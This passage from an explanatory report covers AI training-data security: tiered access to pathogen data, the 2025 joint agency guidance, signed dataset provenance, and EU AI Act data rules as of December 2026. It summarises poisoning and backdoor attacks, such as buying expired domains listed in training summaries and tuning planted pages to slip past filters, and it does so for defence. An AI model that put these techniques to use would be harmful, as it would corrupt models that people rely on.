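The Covid-19 pandemic is the main example of the harm that restricting pathogen data could do. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) recounts that Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

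Under the proposed levels, the genome alone would probably have been level 1, so researchers could still have obtained it fairly easily. Studies of how mutations affected the virus would probably have been level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a significant ongoing outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to decide whether to do so before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

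Governments could make the exemption automatic for any new outbreak until a panel decides otherwise. This would avoid the delay but release the most sensitive findings about a new virus while few people were immune to it. The choice depends partly on whether faster vaccines would save more people than later misuse of the data would kill, which nobody can calculate with much confidence.

Open data also lets other scientists check results. LAION makes this argument for its image lists, because nobody can fully reproduce a study of a model whose training data is secret. Secure research environments are a partial substitute. Some publish a log of every analysis, and other scientists can run the same code on the same data, but only if they are approved.

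Laboratories in poorer countries could have particular trouble meeting the stricter levels, which require identity checks, special security hardware and powerful computers. UNESCO warns that the equipment needed to use open data is already unevenly distributed around the world. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the US government pay for a secure platform so that small laboratories can follow the rules, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Foreign laboratories would benefit only if the platform admitted them and they could afford the fees.

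Controlled access can sometimes help such laboratories. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a separate proposal from the biosecurity organisation NTI, under which developers would offer riskier biological models as online services and check who uses them. A scientist could then use a large model without owning the computers to run it, and the developer could watch for misuse.

Universities give researchers little reason to set up such a service. Promotion committees reward published papers and freely available code, and most would give less credit for a restricted release. The researcher would also have to pay for the service for years. Funders could change this by covering the costs and giving credit for restricted releases.

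Restrictions would also have to be international. If American laboratories restricted a kind of data but laboratories elsewhere kept publishing it, developers everywhere could still download it. Bloomfield and colleagues expect countries will eventually agree on basic rules, because no country gains from the spread of tools for making pandemics. Countries that want to attract biotechnology companies may still be tempted to set looser rules than their neighbours.

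## What official guidance and law require of those who hold AI data

The access levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for pathogen data are voluntary, like most other defences against poisoning and leaks. Security agencies have published detailed advice on protecting AI data. The EU has binding rules, but it has postponed those that deal most directly with faulty and poisoned training data.

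### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* is advice from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government departments, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers three areas of risk:

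- The data supply chain. An organisation that gets a dataset or a model from someone else also gets any false or poisoned material in it.
- Maliciously modified data. This covers poisoning and tampering with the notes that describe a dataset, along with accidental problems such as bias and duplicates.
- Data drift. The data that a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, for instance because a supplier has switched from miles to kilometres.

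Drift is a fault rather than an attack. The agencies say that slow changes in a system's performance suggest drift, while sudden ones suggest that someone has interfered. An operator relying on this rule would miss many backdoors. Hu's poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so watching for a sudden fall in accuracy would not have revealed the poisoning.

The agencies recommend ten practices. Organisations should choose reliable sources and record where data came from, check files against their hashes, sign each approved version, and process data on trusted, isolated systems. They should also sort data by sensitivity and control access to it, encrypt it, keep it on certified devices, use privacy techniques such as masking and differential privacy, erase old drives securely, and reassess the risks regularly. The agencies add that an AI system's output should generally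 have the same classification as the data that went into it, which is sensible given how much training text a model can reproduce.

For link lists and Wikipedia snapshots, the agencies recommend the defences that Carlini's team proposed, and ask maintainers to download their own lists periodically to catch changes. They offer less help with web crawls. They repeat the team's suggestion to trust an item only if it appears on many websites, but the Pravda network could pass that test by repeating a claim across its 97 sites. Few universities or small companies could check a crawl properly, and the agencies advise organisations that cannot do so to avoid using one until better "trust infrastructure" exists.

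Organisations should also ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data, but a supplier could honestly certify a heavily poisoned web crawl if nobody had found the poisoned data yet.

The agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers a small number of poisoned examples. This advice now looks weaker, because Souly's team found later in 2025 that a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

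### Following a signed dataset from publisher to trainer

A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether the file has changed since. Creating one requires the signer's private key, which stays secret. Software uses this key to turn the file's hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

Suppose an agricultural institute publishes 10,000 labelled photographs of apple diseases. A university cleans them, and a company uses the result to train a model that diagnoses sick trees. With the methods that the agencies recommend, the dataset could travel like this:

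1. The institute writes a provenance record stating who took the photographs, when and how, and who labelled them. Its software computes a hash of the photographs and the record together.
2. The software signs the hash with the institute's private key. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, vouches that the public key belongs to the institute.
3. The university downloads the dataset and checks the signature. It removes 300 blurred photographs, crops the rest and records both changes.
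4. The university signs the new version with its own key.
5. The company checks both signatures, signs the copy it received and enters it in an append-only ledger, a log in which people can add entries but cannot change old ones.
6. The company's software checks the ledger again before each training run. If a check fails, staff stop the run and look for the change.

A common way to build such a ledger is to include each entry's hash in the next one:

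*h*ₙ = *H*(*d*ₙ, *r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *d*ₙ is the *n*th version of the dataset, *r*ₙ is its provenance record and *H* is the hash function. If someone alters the institute's photographs, *h*₁ changes and no longer matches the value used to compute *h*₂. An intruder could recalculate all the later hashes, but could not forge their signatures without the private keys.

The records are also useful after training. If the institute learns that a contractor mislabelled 500 photographs, the company can look up which models it trained on them.

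But if the contractor planted the wrong labels before step 1, every signature will still be valid, because a signature identifies who vouched for the data and does not show that the data is true. The agencies give the same warning about content credentials, which are signed notes attached to pictures and other media. Anyone who steals a private key can also sign anything with it, much as an attacker used LiteLLM's exposed key to publish a malicious release.

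Signatures help least with web crawls, because hobbyists do not sign their pages. Common Crawl could sign each snapshot, but the signature would show only that the pages are the ones its crawler fetched.

An append-only record can also conflict with the need to delete data. The agencies accept that organisations may have to remove outdated material, and a company would also have to remove an illegal image or a person's private photograph. The company could keep only hashes and provenance records in the ledger and store the images elsewhere, so that deleting an image would not break the chain.

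The guidance recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. NIST, the US standards agency, published two standards for such signatures in 2024, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205. US federal agencies must follow such standards for most of their systems, while private developers can choose their own methods. The guidance also cites a 2021 report on data supply chains from the European standards body ETSI. That report is informational and imposes no requirements.

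### Where ordinary security practice falls short

Much of the joint guidance would suit any organisation with valuable files. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, examines how far established practice already protects AI data. It divides that data into seven parts: training data, testing data, the model, its architecture (design), its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the interfaces through which other software uses it, and the toolkits for building on it.

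Sherman concludes that many of the risks are familiar. Access controls, encryption and continuous monitoring protect a training set much as they protect payroll records, and documents such as NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, already describe these measures. The leaks at Microsoft and DeepSeek support his view, since ordinary precautions would have prevented them.

He makes exceptions for data poisoning and for neural backdoors, which an attacker hides in a model by tampering with its training data or manipulating its architecture. Access controls don't stop someone who plants a poisoned web page, because the developer's own crawler fetches it. Encryption wouldn't help either, because it would protect the poisoned page along with the others. Developers therefore need filters that can recognise poisoned examples.

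A backdoor can remain in a model even when all its files are intact and properly stored. Sherman argues that to find one, developers must test how the model behaves and examine its architecture. He refers them to emerging research on both problems, but the tests of StarCoder2's filters and Microsoft's backdoor scanner showed that this research is still far from solving either.

Sherman also urges organisations to "Know Your Supplier" by checking that everyone who provides data, models or software takes both ordinary and AI-specific precautions. These checks matter because a breach can begin with someone else's software, as Mercor's did. For simplicity, Sherman leaves out AI agents, such as the ones Hu's team backdoored.

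### What the EU AI Act asks of training data

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for managing the data they use to train and test those systems, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. These practices must cover the data's origin, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, cleaning and labelling, assumptions about what the data measures, and possible biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. A fake medical study would count as an error, but the article does not prescribe how to look for one.

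The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a requirement that high-risk systems resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of ready-made model components, and attacks on confidentiality. The article defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, so the term does not cover a doctored page that a system retrieves, although the broader duty to resist outside interference could.

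Neither article names a technique such as hashing or signing. Technical standards are meant to supply these details, and the law presumes that a provider who follows an official "harmonised" standard complies with the duties it covers. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline that is kept up to date, reports that they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

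According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law, including owners' opt-outs, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what they trained the model on. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary contains. In the summary, providers name the large public datasets they used, describe their crawlers and when they collected the data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

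Providers do not have to list individual pages or reveal the exact mix of sources in the summary. They can also leave out documents that a chatbot retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The summary would therefore not help anyone find the altered Reddit comment that misled a research agent. This rule fits Sherman's warning that policymakers tend to concentrate on one kind of AI data and neglect others.

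Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, notes that unwanted changes in a model's output can originate in its training data as well as in the model or its input. A provider that protected only the model's files would therefore leave the model vulnerable through its training data.

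### Which rules apply in December 2026

The EU postponed Articles 10 and 15 in July 2026, partly because the standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the articles will apply to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring from December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore start selling hiring software in 2026 that was trained on data nobody had checked for poisoning, and never have to comply with Article 10.

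The same regulation added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on companies releasing AI systems whose purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly generate such material without major modification, unless the company has taken adequate precautions. The regulation mentions data cleaning as a possible precaution, which gives developers a legal reason to search their training sets for abuse images, although cleaning alone is unlikely to be enough.

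Another new provision, Article 4a, lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias in AI systems. They may use it only when other data would not work, and they must secure it, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards.

| Rule or document | Whom it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Binding, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
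| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Binding |
| AI Act, ban on systems that generate abuse images | Providers and users | Binding since 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Not yet in application; starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data within its scope | Binding |
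| FIPS 204 and 205 | US federal agencies | Binding on agencies for most systems; advice for others |
| Joint guidance on AI data | Organisations that use AI | Advice |
| ETSI's 2021 report | Anyone who manages AI data | Information only |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about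 safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Compliance with the duty to publish summaries is patchy. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project by the Irish research group AIAL, found 80 summaries but none for another 46 models that the group believes need one. The second figure is preliminary, and the researchers may have missed some summaries. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, the best came mostly from smaller and more open developers, such as the French company Pleias. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. AIAL cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

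### Whether a list of sources helps attackers

Outsiders found identity documents in CommonPool and links to abuse images in LAION-5B because they could read the lists. But attackers can also use a published list to see which websites a developer copies. They could check the domains in a training summary for lapsed registrations, as Carlini's team did with image datasets, then buy the lapsed ones and wait for the developer's next crawl.

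How much an attacker gains from learning a company's data sources depends on what was already public. Anyone can look up which pages Common Crawl holds, so naming it as a source reveals little about where to plant text. Attackers can also easily guess that the largest websites are included. A company that runs a private crawler reveals more by listing its domains, especially the lesser-known ones.

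Publishing the filtering rules can also help an attacker, who can then test poisoned pages before putting them online. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Feedback from filters did little to help Graf's planted comments, but one formatting change got most of a tarpit's pages past FineWeb's filters. An attacker who controls a whole page can probably benefit far more than one who can only add a comment.

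The EU does not require developers' summaries to be that detailed. The Commission limited the detail to protect trade secrets, which also denies attackers a list of exact pages but makes the summaries less useful to auditors. If a developer trained on text from all 33.6 million domains in Common Crawl's June 2026 snapshot, a list of the top 10% would contain about 3.4 million names, and a small site full of planted text could easily be among the 30 million left out.

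Disclosure at this level seems worth the risk, because attackers can already guess many of the sources, while copyright owners and researchers have few other ways to learn what a company used. Developers can reduce the risk by checking whether a domain has expired or changed owners before they crawl it again.

A developer could give approved auditors access to page addresses and filter settings in a secure research environment, as Bloomfield's team proposed for pathogen data. It could also publish a hash of the full list of addresses when it releases the model. The hash would not reveal the addresses, but auditors could later use it to confirm that they had received the original list.

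### Who can act on each exposure

The table lists the main measures against each exposure. Most of the people and organisations in the third column have no specific legal duty to take these measures.

| Exposure | Measure | Who must act | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped images on expired domains | Publish hashes and check them at download | Dataset maintainers and developers | Images that were false from the start; harmless edits that fail the check |
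| Wikipedia edits timed for a snapshot | Copy articles in random order, or hold them for review | Wikimedia Foundation | Subtle edits that nobody notices |
| Backdoors from a small number of documents | Filter data, test the model and check an agent's commands | Developers and operators | Unknown triggers; code with hidden flaws |
| Planted comments and faulty pages | Check comments separately and give trusted sources more weight | Developers and website operators | False claims in good English |
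| Propaganda in archives and search results | Block known sites, and warn when a claim has only one interested source | Developers and search engines | The same claims on other sites |
| Fake studies | Look for independent confirmation and check retraction records | Journals and developers | Late retractions; real discoveries that look unsupported |
| Personal documents and nameless records | Collect less and control access | Dataset maintainers and data holders | Copies that others already have |
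| Exposed keys and internal files | Scan for keys, cancel leaked ones and limit what links allow | Owners of the keys and files | Data taken before the owner noticed |
| Training data that a model reproduces | Remove duplicates and train with differential privacy | Developers | Weaker performance; models already released |
| Links to abuse images | Compare files with child-protection hash lists | Dataset maintainers and developers | Images not yet on a list; old copies |
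| Hazardous pathogen data | Grade access by risk | Governments and laboratories | Data that is already public; countries with looser rules |
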